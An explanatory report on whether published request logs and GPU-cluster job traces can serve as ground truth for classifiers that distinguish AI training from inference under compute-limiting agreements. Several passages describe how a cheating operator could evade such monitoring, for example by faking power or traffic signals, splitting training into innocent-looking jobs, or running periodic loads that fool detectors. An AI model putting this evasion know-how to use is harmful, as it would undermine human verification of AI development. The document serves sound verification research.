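# Published production traces as ground truth for telling AI training from inference

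## What a workload classifier must decide and what counts as ground truth

A workload classifier is a program that takes measurements of a computer chip, a cluster or a whole data centre and reports what kind of work the hardware is doing. The two kinds that matter most in AI governance are training, which produces or changes an AI model, and inference, which uses a finished model to answer a request. Both run on the same accelerators (chips, mostly GPUs, designed for large matrix multiplications), often in the same buildings. Some proposals for international agreements would limit training but not inference. Under such an agreement, an inspector who is not allowed to read the operator's code would have to tell the two apart using external measurements such as power draw or network traffic.

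Nobody can build a workload classifier, or measure how often it errs, without examples whose true class is already known, which are called its ground truth. Published records of real computing clusters are an obvious candidate, though companies and researchers released them mostly to help engineers schedule jobs and save money.

### Training and inference as computations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, arranged in layers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). A forward pass runs the tokens through the layers in order, multiplying by each layer's weights, and the last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token.

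Training repeats a step with three parts. A forward pass over a batch of example text yields predictions, and a loss function measures how wrong they are. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and works out the gradient: for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Last comes the weight update, in which an optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write the step in roughly this form:

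gᵢ = ∇L(f(Xᵢ; Wᵢ))

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the i-th batch, Wᵢ the weights at that point, f the model, L the loss, and u a fairly simple function of the gradients so far. The common optimisers fit this form, as do those used in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output.

One chip is far too slow for a large training run, so developers use data parallelism: they put copies of the model on many groups of chips and give each copy a different part of the batch. Before each update, the copies must add up their gradients in an all-reduce, an exchange in which every chip contributes numbers and receives the sum. Thousands of chips therefore alternate between computing and exchanging at the same time, and this cycle can be visible in a data centre's power consumption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart,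 2024) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, during which consumption jumped by tens of megawatts at a time.

Inference needs only the forward pass, and the weights stay fixed. Serving a language model has two phases. In prefill, the chips read the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results for every token in the KV cache (named for the "keys" and "values" that later tokens look up). In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and each forward pass reuses the cache instead of reading the prompt again. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, but during decode the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so utilisation and power draw fall. Scher and Thiergart suggest that alternating between the phases could give inference its own pattern of fluctuations. Users also choose when to send requests, so the load on a chat service rises and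 falls with their activity.

Put like this, the two sound easy to separate, and for a small model on a single chip they may well be. The trouble starts when the model is too big for one chip. Operators then split it up, in several ways that they often combine:

- Tensor parallelism divides each layer's arithmetic among several chips, which must combine their partial results during every forward pass, commonly by an all-reduce. This is the same type of exchange that sums gradients in training.
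- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks of which each token visits only a few. The experts sit on different chips, and tokens travel out to them and back.
- Disaggregation runs prefill on one group of machines and decode on another, and moves the KV cache between them over the network.

A busy cluster that serves a large model in this way produces heavy, regular traffic among chips working in lockstep, and a full queue of requests can keep their load nearly constant. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that traffic inside a server may therefore be a poor guide, since training and inference both benefit from splitting work there. They consider traffic between copies of a model more promising, because copies must share gradients during training but have nothing to exchange when answering different users. In November 2024, they estimated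 that efficient inference needs dozens to low hundreds of closely linked chips, and that large training runs need thousands. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge architecturally.

Reinforcement learning is training that can look like inference. The model can spend a large part of a run generating answers, through prefill and decode, between weight updates. The right label for an hour of this work is "training", even if the chips spent most of it on inference.

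### Why an agreement would separate them

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk from AI, ask how states could verify that known chips are not taking part in a large training run. They use the size of a run as a rough measure of how dangerous the resulting model might be, and note that existing laws already use thresholds of this kind. A total ban on computing would be trivial to verify, because a chip without power cannot train anything. But AI systems in service may be earning a lot of money or supporting critical services, so they look for methods that let permitted work continue. They acknowledge that run size is an imperfect measure, because danger may later come from inference or further training of existing models, and better algorithms will shrink the run that a dangerous model requires. Baker and colleagues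 consider rules that cover deployment as well as development, including a halt on both for a model whose risks nobody can manage. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a simpler 2025 proposal, under which states would monitor and restrict training above certain compute thresholds and allow inference.

In these schemes, verifiers use the classifier's output to add up how a site's chip-hours were spent, which they call compute accounting. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the smallest prohibited training run would take 2 million. To clear itself, the operator must show that more than 5.2 million chip-hours went to something else. If the classifier mistakes training for inference, a cheating operator can hide prohibited training. If it mistakes inference for training, an honest operator is left with hours it cannot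 explain. The acceptable rate of each error depends on what states plan to do after an alarm.

Baker and colleagues describe a finer version, in which the verifier counts only chip-hours whose physical signature matches a specific workload that the operator has declared and the verifier has checked. The label "inference" is too coarse for this version, so the ground truth must also include which model was running and on what hardware.

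### What a verifier can measure

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud providers could help regulators, gives the fullest list of observables. Scher and Thiergart considered much the same list for a harder case, a state that is trying to cheat, and roughly rated each method's feasibility.

| Observable | Expected difference between training and inference | Scher and Thiergart's rating |
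|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in one workload | A large training run occupies thousands of chips for many days | Low |
| Power draw | Follows how hard the chips are working, though how closely is unclear | Medium |
| Utilisation of cores and memory | Roughly constant in training, variable in inference | Medium |
| Traffic between servers | Gradients in training, little more than tokens in inference | High |
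| Traffic within a server | Different patterns of splitting the work | Medium |
| Numerical precision | Supposedly higher in training, but large runs have used low precision | Low |
| Changes to weights in memory | Training rewrites the weights repeatedly | Medium |

The one "High" rating belongs to a scheme that caps the bandwidth between small pods of chips, leaving enough for tokens but not for gradients, which restricts the hardware more than it classifies workloads. Scher and Thiergart think a state could fake many of the other signals with a tolerable loss of performance, for instance by accepting training that runs 20% slower. Heim and colleagues add another clue, that a cluster exchanges little data with the internet during a training run.

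It also matters who takes the measurements. Software on the operator's own machines can report utilisation, memory use and power from counters on the chip, which the operator may be able to falsify. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* relies on such counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) argues that current GPUs offer little telemetry an outsider can trust, and tries to infer activity from how long set computations take and how memory behaves. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) bypass the chip's own reporting with a probe that measures the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 ten million times a second. A meter on a building's power feed would be easier to guard than thousands of such probes, but it would measure only the combined draw of everything inside.

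### How a classifier is built

The builder first records one or more observables while hardware runs known work, then cuts the recording into windows of, say, a few seconds or minutes. For each window, the builder computes features, which are numbers that summarise it, such as mean power, the size of power swings, and the strength of any oscillation at a given frequency. The builder also labels each window "training", "inference" or perhaps "neither", since people use GPUs for physics and graphics too. A rule then links the features to the labels. It may be a threshold that an engineer sets by hand, or a statistical model that a machine-learning program fits to the examples.

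The builder must keep some labelled examples out of this process to serve as a test set. The classifier's error rate on the test set is the estimate of its error rate in use. If two windows from the same run land on opposite sides of the split, the classifier can score well by recognising that run. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the worst of this problem. They recorded 930 five-second traces covering seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI workloads, and tested their classifier on models that were not in its training data. They used the same chip throughout, so the test could not measure how a change of chip would affect the results. Whether the builder holds out a model, a chip type or a whole company, the resulting error rate is an estimate only for workloads that resemble the test set.

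Heim and colleagues sketch how a cloud company might classify workloads. It would list the few hardware configurations big enough for frontier training, collect labelled measurements on each, and set thresholds or fit a classifier. It would then use the result to check what customers declare, and inquire further wherever confidence is low. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba had all published research on the technical data they gather from their clusters. For the labelled measurements, Heim and colleagues suggested Alibaba's and Google's public cluster datasets as material for developing classification techniques.

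Production traces are appealing because of the weaknesses that the same passage identifies in the alternative. Academic classifiers had reached high scores, but researchers had mostly produced the labelled data by running the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software and datasets than real customers would use. Records from production clusters should not have that uniformity. However, the passage does not describe what the public datasets record or how their entries were labelled.

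It also assumes that a cloud company is monitoring its customers and can trust its own meters and records. When states monitor each other, the operator may be the one cheating. Scher and Thiergart point out that there is then in effect a single customer, who can break a large job into innocent-looking pieces.

### Four conditions for ground truth

For a classifier that states would rely on, published data have to meet four conditions:

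1. Signal: the data record the observable that the verifier would measure, in enough detail to show the difference.
2. Labels: there is good reason to believe that each example is what its label claims.
3. Coverage: the examples come from the kinds of chips, models and serving systems that the agreement would monitor.
4. Look-alikes: the examples include the permitted work that is easiest to mistake for training.

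Suppose an inspector wants to classify a data centre's workload from a meter on its power feed, and a company has published a month of request logs from its chat service, with the arrival time, prompt length and answer length of each request. Every entry is inference beyond reasonable doubt, but the log doesn't record power. To turn requests into a power curve, somebody has to assume a chip, a serving program and a rule for grouping requests into batches, and a classifier fitted to the result learns those assumptions along with the facts. A real power record can also be too coarse, since one reading a minute will not show a training step that lasts five seconds.

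Labels can also be wrong for mundane reasons. For example, a shared cluster might have separate queues named "training" and "inference", and an engineer might fine-tune a model in the inference queue every evening because the wait is shorter. The published job record would then label some training as inference, and a classifier fitted to it would learn to classify similar jobs the same way. If the mislabelled jobs are in the test set, a classifier that correctly identifies them as training is scored as wrong. Under a treaty, labels may also be deliberately false, because the party vouching for them may have a reason to lie.

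The recordings also need to cover the kinds of workload the classifier will be used on. Suppose a team builds its classifier on recordings from 2020, made on eight-chip servers that trained and ran image-recognition models, and it scores very well on held-out recordings. The agreement, however, applies to a cluster of 20,000 chips serving a mixture-of-experts language model, with prefill and decode on separate machines. None of the recordings involves more than one server, so the score does not estimate the classifier's accuracy on that cluster. Heim and colleagues expect signatures to change as architectures, training algorithms and chips change, and say that classification techniques will need regular updating, so even a collection with good coverage goes out of date. Scher and Thiergart raise the same worry for inspections across borders, where the software, the models and even the chips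 may differ from those the classifier was trained on.

The fourth condition is the easiest to overlook, because a dataset can fail it and still produce a perfect test score. For example, a publisher might run a language model over its archive every night. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the software sends documents through in large batches of equal size, on all chips at once, and power rises and falls as each batch starts and finishes. If the classifier's only examples of inference came from a daytime chat service with irregular load, it will mistake this job for training every night, despite having made no errors in testing.

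In simulation, inference with a periodic power draw can fool rules meant to detect training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three decision rules on modelled power traces, using 200 five-minute traces for each class of load. One load was ordinary inference whose power the researchers moved up and down by half, in a square wave, a little less than once a second. It received a training score of 1.00 under all three rules. An actual training load, of an asynchronous type that lacks the usual lockstep, scored only 0.59 and 0.47 under two of them. Because the researchers constructed the square wave themselves, the result doesn't show how often real services pulse this way. Measuring that would require records from real services, with enough detail to show a pulse of about a second.

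## Request logs from language-model services

Several companies and research groups have published request logs, which engineers use to test serving software against real demand. Someone building a classifier can also use each log entry as an already labelled example of inference.

### The published logs

Microsoft has released three logs from Azure, its cloud platform. *Azure LLM inference trace 2023* samples two services on 11 November 2023. Each line records only the time of the call, the number of prompt tokens and the number of generated tokens. *Azure LLM inference trace 2024* has the same fields and covers 10 to 19 May 2024, with one file for a coding service and one for a conversation service.

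Microsoft added the 2024 release to the front page of its trace collection on 10 September 2024 and removed the conversation file on 28 September, with the note "We need to investigate the spikes at around 500 input tokens." The note gives no cause for the spikes. They could come from a logging error or from real traffic, for instance if a popular application wraps every question in the same template. Microsoft left the dataset's description online, but it is unclear whether the file ever came back. Prompt lengths in copies downloaded before the removal are suspect.

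The third Azure log includes both text-only and image-and-text requests. Qiu, Biswas and colleagues (2025) published it in *ModServe* as a week's sample from one production cluster that many customers share. In November 2025, Microsoft linked its publication record for the paper to a description of the dataset in the same collection.

For *BurstGPT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) installed a logging engine at a customer of Microsoft's Azure, a regional provider that offers OpenAI's models to more than 3,000 users through Azure. Over 213 days they recorded 10.31 million requests, more than 90% of which came through the API (the interface for software) rather than a chat window. Release 1.1 of the data is about half that size. Wang and colleagues promised in the release notes to add session identifiers and elapsed times.

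Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, serves its chatbot Kimi with a system called Mooncake. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Mooncake* that the system runs on thousands of machines and processes more than 100 billion tokens a day. It puts prefill and decode on separate machines and keeps a shared store of KV caches, so that a new request can reuse the cache of an earlier one that began with the same text. Moonshot's logs therefore have an extra field, a list of numbers identifying the blocks of text in each prompt. The first log came out on 9 July 2024, and the project's release notes date an updated version to 21 February 2025. The update contains two sets of production records, one for conversations and one for tools and agents, and a third set that is synthetic. A March 2026 copy of the project's repository still contains the folder for that release.

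Alibaba's study uses far more data but releases less of it. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NSDI conference in May 2026, analyses 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio. The researchers published no full log, for confidentiality, but released a program that generates artificial workloads, along with sanitised parameters describing real clients and a selection of conversations as hashed tokens.

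The newest log is from a marketplace where customers can choose among dozens of models. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.48 billion requests collected there over four months and records which model received each one.

| Log | Where it comes from | Period | Requests | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure 2023 | Two Azure services (sample) | 11 November 2023 | Not stated | Time, prompt length, answer length |
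| Microsoft, Azure 2024 | Two Azure services (sample) | 10–19 May 2024 | Not stated | The same |
| Qiu and colleagues, Azure multimodal | One Azure cluster (sample) | One week | Not stated | Times and lengths, plus images |
| Wang and colleagues, BurstGPT 1.1 | One regional Azure customer | 121 days | 5.29 million | Time, model, lengths, chat or API |
| kvcache-ai, Mooncake | Moonshot AI's Kimi | Published July 2024, updated February 2025 | Not stated | Time, lengths, block numbers |
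| Xiang and colleagues, ServeGen | Alibaba Cloud Model Studio | Four months | 3.54 billion studied | Parameters for generating requests |
| Zhang and colleagues, FineServe | A global model marketplace | Four months | 1.48 billion | Time, model, lengths |

### What anonymisation takes out

All of these publishers withheld the plain text of the prompts. Even Microsoft's own researchers could not see it, because of privacy requirements such as the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. When they replay the log on test machines, they send filler prompts of the recorded length and force the model to produce the recorded number of tokens. In the notes to both the 2023 and 2024 logs, Microsoft argues that the missing text does not affect its results, because the performance it measures depends only on input and output sizes.

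That claim is reasonable for a simple serving system but holds less well for newer ones. In a mixture-of-experts model, the text determines which experts each token visits, which affects which chips are busy and how much data moves between them. DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also generates several candidate tokens at once and then verifies them (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). How many candidates survive depends on how predictable the text is. Filler text could therefore produce a different pattern of work from the real prompts, even if every length is correct.

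Caching also depends on the prompt text, and Moonshot preserved the useful part of that information. Its system cuts each prompt into blocks and computes a hash for each one, a short code derived from the block's content and everything before it. Two prompts share a block's hash only if they are identical up to the end of that block. Before publishing, Moonshot replaced the hashes with arbitrary numbers, so a reader can see that two prompts began with the same text but not what the text was.

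The two text-only Azure logs, BurstGPT 1.1 and the Mooncake log also have no field that identifies which customer sent a request. This omission protects customers and may not matter for many engineering tests, but Alibaba's study suggests that it matters a great deal for reconstructing the load on a cluster.

### Why pooled arrival statistics mislead

Engineers who lack a suitable log usually generate a synthetic one. They draw the gaps between requests from one statistical distribution and the lengths from another, independently. The usual measure of irregularity is the coefficient of variation of the gaps, their standard deviation divided by their mean. It equals 1 if requests arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), and higher values mean requests come in bursts.

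Xiang and colleagues found that no single distribution describes real request arrivals. In 20-minute samples from three general-purpose models, the best fit was a gamma distribution for the largest, a Weibull distribution for the middle one and an exponential distribution for the smallest. The largest model's traffic was bursty on Monday and Tuesday but less so by Thursday. Average prompt length varied by a factor of up to 1.63 within a day, independently of answer length.

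Separating the traffic by client removed most of this disorder. On the smallest of the three models, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. Individually, the big clients had stable burstiness and often stable lengths, and only their request rates varied much. The pattern of the pooled traffic changed whenever a big client sent more or fewer requests. For example, the average prompt length across the service fell when one bursty client with short prompts became busier during the night.

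Drawing times and lengths independently destroys this link. Suppose a service's ordinary clients send 10 requests a second, each 2,000 tokens long, and for one minute in every ten another client adds 90 requests a second of 200 tokens each. The true prefill load is 20,000 tokens a second in quiet minutes and 38,000 during the burst. The average length over the whole period is about 1,150 tokens. If an engineer keeps the true arrival times but draws each length at random from all the requests, the load averages about 11,500 tokens a second in quiet minutes and 115,000 in the burst, so the burst multiplies the load by ten instead of slightly less than two. A classifier trained on such power curves would learn that inference is much more erratic than it is, and might then misclassify the real, steadier service as training.

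With other clients, the error could go the other way. Xiang and colleagues compared real and resampled traffic in three-second windows. The pooled method often produced too narrow a range of request rates and barely reproduced the relation between rate and length. Their own method, which samples each client separately and then combines the traffic, came much closer on both. That comparison used Alibaba's real clients to reproduce Alibaba's own traffic, so it is weaker evidence of how well the method would reproduce another company's traffic.

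Scaling a small log up to the size of a large cluster causes a similar problem. In BurstGPT, ChatGPT requests arrived on average once every 53 seconds through the chat service and about once every five seconds through the API. To load even a single A800 chip, Wang and colleagues replayed the log ten times faster than it was recorded. But faster replay also shortens the time people take to read an answer and type the next question, which is typically around 100 seconds in Alibaba's data. Xiang and colleagues tried two ways of scaling up multi-turn traffic from a reasoning model. Compressing all the gaps made the traffic highly bursty, while adding more conversations and keeping their internal pauses made it steadier than the original.

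The concentration of clients also limits how much evidence a log contains. If a few dozen customers sent most of a log's billions of requests, the number of independent behaviours is closer to a few dozen. A builder who trains on the first half of such a log and tests on the second half will have the same big customers in both. Without client identifiers, nobody can test only on customers held out of training. Traffic to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was less concentrated, with the ten largest of 25,913 clients sending half the requests, and arrivals were close to Poisson.

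The daily cycle in user requests, perhaps the most intuitive sign of inference, varies from service to service. Alibaba's load peaked in the afternoon and dropped in the early morning. BurstGPT's chat requests followed the working week, while its API requests followed no regular schedule. Zhang and colleagues saw no pronounced daily cycle in total request volume, which they attributed to the marketplace's worldwide customer base. A rule that treats a flat daily load as a sign of training would have raised false alarms there, assuming that power followed the number of requests.

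### Two requests from Kimi

A request log does not fully determine the physical signal, even when its arrival times, lengths and pattern of repeated text are correct. Two sample records in the README of kvcache-ai's *Mooncake* repository (2024) make it possible to work out how much of the signal is left undetermined.

The first prompt has 6,955 tokens and received a 52-token answer. It occupies 14 blocks of up to 512 tokens each, numbered 46 to 57, 2353 and 2354. The second prompt has 6,472 tokens and received a 26-token answer. It occupies 13 blocks, numbered 46 to 57 and 2366. Both prompts therefore begin with the same 12 blocks, or 6,144 tokens, perhaps a long set of instructions or a shared document, and only the last 328 tokens of the second prompt are new.

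The size of the KV cache that each prompt produces depends on the model's design. Zhao and colleagues give the size per token for three models at 16-bit precision, and multiplication does the rest:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-2.5 72B | LLaMA-3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache per token | 70.272 KB | 327.680 KB | 516.096 KB |
| First prompt (6,955 tokens) | 0.49 GB | 2.28 GB | 3.59 GB |
| Second prompt (6,472 tokens) | 0.45 GB | 2.12 GB | 3.34 GB |
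| Shared beginning (6,144 tokens) | 0.43 GB | 2.01 GB | 3.17 GB |
| New part of the second prompt (328 tokens) | 0.02 GB | 0.11 GB | 0.17 GB |

DeepSeek-V3 has the most total weights of the three models but by far the smallest cache, because it stores the cache in compressed form. Cache size therefore couldn't be inferred even from the size of the model.

A request's line in the log doesn't determine how much of this cache crosses the network, because that depends on how the operator has arranged the machines. The second request, served by Qwen-2.5 72B, has a 26-token answer. If one server does both prefill and decode and already holds the shared beginning in memory, no cache needs to move between servers. If decode happens on another machine, the full 2.12 GB may have to move there. If the shared beginning was also stored on a third machine, the prefill machine must first fetch another 2.01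 GB, for a total of about 4.1 GB. With DeepSeek-V3, the same three-machine arrangement would move about 0.9 GB.

Scher and Thiergart expected inference to need little bandwidth between servers because it would send little more than tokens, while training would send gradients. But inference can also move caches between servers. Stored as four-byte numbers, the first prompt's tokens take up 28 KB, and the Qwen cache made from them is about 80,000 times larger. A full set of gradients for a 72-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision is about 144 GB, which equals the caches of 63 such prompts, and a busy service could move that much quickly. The traffic would still look different in some respects, since caches flow from prefill machines to decode machines while gradients pass among machines with the same role. A bandwidth cap between pods could also still work as intended if the prefill and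 decode machines sit inside the same small pod. But a classifier that relies on traffic volume needs examples of inference with cache transfers, and a request log doesn't record those transfers.

Computing load is just as open. Qin and colleagues estimate the arithmetic in prefill for a prompt of n tokens as

flops(n) = l × (a·n²·d + b·n·d²)

where l is the number of layers, d the width of the model, and a and b are constants. For LLaMA3-70B they use l = 80, d = 8,192, a = 4 and b = 22. Reusing the cache for the first p tokens saves approximately flops(p). With n = 6,472, the formula gives about 874 trillion operations, which would keep eight A800 chips busy for 0.35 seconds at their theoretical peak. With the 6,144 shared tokens already in the cache, about 50 trillion operations remain, or 0.02 seconds. Real chips run below their peak, so both times would be longer, but the ratio of about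 18 to 1 would be similar. The Mooncake log at least shows that reuse was possible. In the text-only Azure logs and BurstGPT nothing separates a prompt that needs the full computation from one that needs a twentieth of it.

Whether reuse saves time depends in turn on the hardware. The same authors calculate that loading the cache for an 8,192-token beginning is faster than recomputing it if the cache arrives at more than 6 GB a second on a server with eight A800 chips, or 19 GB a second on one with eight of the faster H800 chips. An operator might therefore have good reason to move caches around on one cluster and recompute them on another, even for identical requests.

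Readers can't look up any of this for Kimi because the records don't include the names of the model or the machines. To protect proprietary information, Qin and colleagues reported detailed experiments on a dummy model with LLaMA3-70B's architecture.

When a prompt includes images, even its length in tokens depends on the model. Qiu and colleagues report that an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,280 tokens in InternVL-2.5 26B and 7,290 in LLaVA-OneVision 7B. Applying a token count from one model's log to the other would therefore give an error of almost a factor of six.

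### Realistic demand, without the machines

These logs give someone building a classifier a realistic picture of demand, including how long prompts and answers are, how often prompts repeat, and how sharply the load jumps from one second to the next. On the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, the busiest 5% of seconds in an hour carried at least 9.5% of the requests, and up to 15–18% for small models at certain times. Builders can use this data to check whether an artificial inference workload is plausible, or feed it to a program that replays the requests on real or simulated hardware. NVIDIA's *Trace Replay with Mooncake Traces* describes one such program, which requires the user to specify the model.

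The logs can also help in choosing which permitted workloads to include in a test set. Xiang and colleagues think that some of the bursts on their general-purpose models come from programs submitting requests in batches, much like the overnight document job that could fool a classifier. Requests with images are another candidate. In the Azure multimodal log, they came in bursts that were largely independent of the text traffic, and some services sent 16 times as many images per request as others. On a test server with eight A100 chips, Qiu and colleagues found that turning images into tokens kept the chips' computing cores close to 100% active. A long run of image-heavy requests might therefore hold utilisation high and level for some time, which is how Heim and colleagues expect training to look. The log shows that such bursts of demand occur in practice, but not whether the resulting power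 draw would resemble that of a training run.

To help tell training from inference, a request log would need a physical signal, and none of these logs has a field for power, chip utilisation or network traffic. The *LLM Trace Archive*, from atlarge-research, claims that its traces were the first to relate token counts to latency. If that is right, until recently no published log recorded how long each request took. The group made those traces on a cluster with a single type of chip, the NVIDIA A10, running an 8-billion-parameter model, which is very different from the systems an agreement would cover.

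Somebody with a separate power recording could not simply match it to a log either, because the two would have to cover the same machines, and the published fields contain no server, building or chip count. Alibaba's platform has on the order of 10,000 GPUs spread over dozens of regions and zones, and the marketplace has a similar number in more than 4,000 locations or servers around the world. The Azure logs are samples, so the chips were also handling requests that the logs leave out. BurstGPT covers one customer's requests to a service that presumably had many others. The logs also don't show how work was divided among chips. DeepSeek, for instance, spreads the experts over groups of different sizes for prefill and for decode, but Zhao and colleagues disclosed this in a paper about the system, and request logs don't include it.

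The labels are good, since each line records inference by the service that answered it. Some customers may have been collecting answers to train another model, and their requests would look like anyone else's, but the serving chips were still doing inference. The larger gap is that the logs contain no training. If somebody turned them into believable power or traffic signals, they could help estimate how often a classifier mistakes ordinary serving for training, but not how often it would miss a training run. The job records that cluster schedulers keep do include training, and Alibaba has published some of those too.

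## Job records from shared GPU clusters

When many teams share a cluster, a program called a scheduler decides which machines run each job and when. It keeps a record of each job that includes the user, the number of chips requested, the start and end times, and usually whether the job finished or crashed. One cluster often runs both training and inference, so its job records can supply examples of both.

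The largest published collection of job records comes from Alibaba Serverless Infrastructure (ASI), a cluster shared by Alibaba's departments. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), presented in July at the operating systems conference OSDI, analyses six months of these records. Two older traces, one from Alibaba and one from Shanghai AI Laboratory, are much smaller, but their publishers documented every column, so it is easier to check what data they offer someone building a classifier.

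### Jobs, tasks and instances

Job records can have three levels: jobs, tasks and instances. An instance is one copy of a task's program running on one machine. The documentation of Alibaba's *cluster-trace-gpu-v2020* (2021) gives the example of a job with two tasks. One task is a parameter server, a program that stores a model's weights during training, and it runs as a single instance with six processor cores and no GPU. The other task runs as two instances, known as workers, each with four cores and half a GPU. The whole job therefore requests 14 cores and one GPU.

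A job as a whole is classed as training or inference, but hardware readings are often recorded per instance or per machine, so whoever builds the dataset has to apply the job's label to those readings. A parameter server, for example, can be part of a training job and never use a GPU. Giving every instance its job's label would therefore teach the classifier that an idle GPU can be a sign of training. In *MLaaS in the Wild*, Weng, Xiao and colleagues found that around 18% of instances in the 2020 trace barely used GPUs, so this problem would come up often there.

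Percentages also depend on whether one counts jobs or GPU-hours. Suppose a cluster runs 99 evaluation jobs, each on one GPU for one hour, and one training job on 100 GPUs for 99 hours. Training is then 1% of the jobs but 99% of the GPU-hours.

### Alibaba's 2020 trace

The 2020 trace covers July and August of that year on a platform with 6,742 GPUs, where more than 1,300 users ran both training and inference. The trace has no field that distinguishes training from inference. Weng and colleagues explain that the scheduler handled containers (sealed packages of software) and had no information about what ran inside them.

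Alibaba examined some of the jobs by hand and added the name of the application, such as "bert" (a language model) or "ctr" (predicting whether people will click on something). About 9% of instances have such a name, but people both train and use these models, so the name doesn't show whether a job is training or inference. Task names are a slightly better clue. Alibaba associates parameter servers and workers with training, and evaluators with inference, but one sample record has a task named "tensorflow", after software that does both. In August 2022, Alibaba added a folder of step times for distributed training jobs, so at least those jobs are known to be training.

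The platform measured running tasks every 15 seconds, but the released table has only one row of averages for each instance and GPU, plus peak memory use. If a training job keeps its GPU at 50% for an hour, and a service is fully busy for half an hour and idle for the other half, both appear as 50%. The table therefore omits the difference in steadiness that a classifier might have used to tell them apart.

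Alibaba gave a common group tag to instances with similar scripts, parameters and data sources. Users repeated 65% of the tasks at least five times during the two months, so a random split would put runs of the same task in both the training data and the test set. A builder can use the group tag to keep all of those runs in the same set.

The chips are mostly NVIDIA's T4, P100 and V100, and the median instance used about 4% of one GPU's computing capacity, so the cluster is very different from one that trains or serves a large language model. Researchers still use the trace to study scheduling. *ATLAS*, a cleaned version of it, is advertised as having "ground-truth processing times", which are how long each job took, not what kind of job it was. Alibaba also published a 2023 trace from more than 6,200 GPUs and used it to test ways of packing jobs onto machines.

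### Acme and language-model pre-training

Shanghai AI Lab's *AcmeTrace* includes a type for each job and hardware readings over time, both of which the 2020 release lacks. It covers March to August 2023 on two clusters with a total of 4,704 A100 chips.

The trace covers real language-model pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The laboratory used the clusters to develop its InternLM models, which range from 7 billion to 123 billion parameters. The accompanying paper, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), describes long pre-training jobs and the hardware failures that interrupted them.

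Acme has no serving jobs. The closest thing to inference is evaluation, in which engineers test a model on standard questions. Li and colleagues put evaluation at 93% of Acme's jobs, most of them short and small. Even these jobs are only partly inference. One evaluation on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data and another 19.0% checking whether the model's programs worked, so the GPU was doing inference for only about half the time. A classifier fitted to Acme alone would learn to tell pre-training from evaluation, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it recognises a chat service.

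The job table lists each job's type, number of servers and GPUs, times and final status. All four sample rows in the documentation have the type "Other", including one for a job that requested 64 GPUs and failed after 18 seconds. An early step for a builder would be to count how many of the large jobs have a more informative type.

The hardware files are much more detailed. They contain readings taken from each server every 15 seconds, and a script in a copy of *AcmeTrace* lists the counters, which include GPU power, the activity of the arithmetic units, and network traffic sent and received. The files also include separate power readings for several server models. Readings 15 seconds apart cannot correctly show a cycle shorter than 30 seconds, so they are too infrequent to show the rhythm of training steps. They can show the general power level, long pauses, and when a job starts or crashes.

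The dataset doesn't link its job table to its hardware files. The job table records how many servers a job used but not which ones, and the hardware files identify servers by address without naming the jobs. A builder could try to match them by time, since a 64-GPU job that starts at 11:01 should make eight servers busy at about 11:01. This might work well for a pre-training job that fills a large part of a cluster, because few other jobs could explain such a change. It would be much less reliable for an eight-GPU job on one of several hundred servers. The method would also favour jobs whose servers start together and stay busy together. These jobs look most like textbook training, so the classifier's test score would be too high.

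### What ASI contains

The ASI trace is far bigger than either of these. It covers 14 million jobs that 81 departments ran over six months in 2025, on 155,410 GPUs in 37,707 servers. The departments work on e-commerce, advertising, logistics and other businesses, and run recommendation and image-recognition models as well as generative AI.

The chips come from several vendors. Li and colleagues disguise the non-NVIDIA ones with names such as XPU-A, and four of these types account for 59% of the GPUs. The variety improves coverage, since a monitored site may well have chips that no academic laboratory has tested. But because the names are disguised, a builder cannot buy the same chips and record their power.

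Each job has one of four main types:

| Type | What it includes | Share | High-priority part | Utilisation over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online inference | Services for users or other urgent requests | 54.6% | 99.6% | Follows the time of day |
| Offline inference | Batch work, such as evaluating models or generating data | 21.6% | 1.4% | Drops at weekends |
| Training | Anything from training a model from scratch to brief fine-tuning | 19.5% | 94.1% | No daily cycle |
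| Development | Interactive sessions for writing and debugging code | 3.4% | 99.6% | Not described |

It is unclear whether the shares are of jobs, requested GPUs or GPU-hours. Li and colleagues call them a "job type distribution" in a caption and a share of "the workload" in the text.

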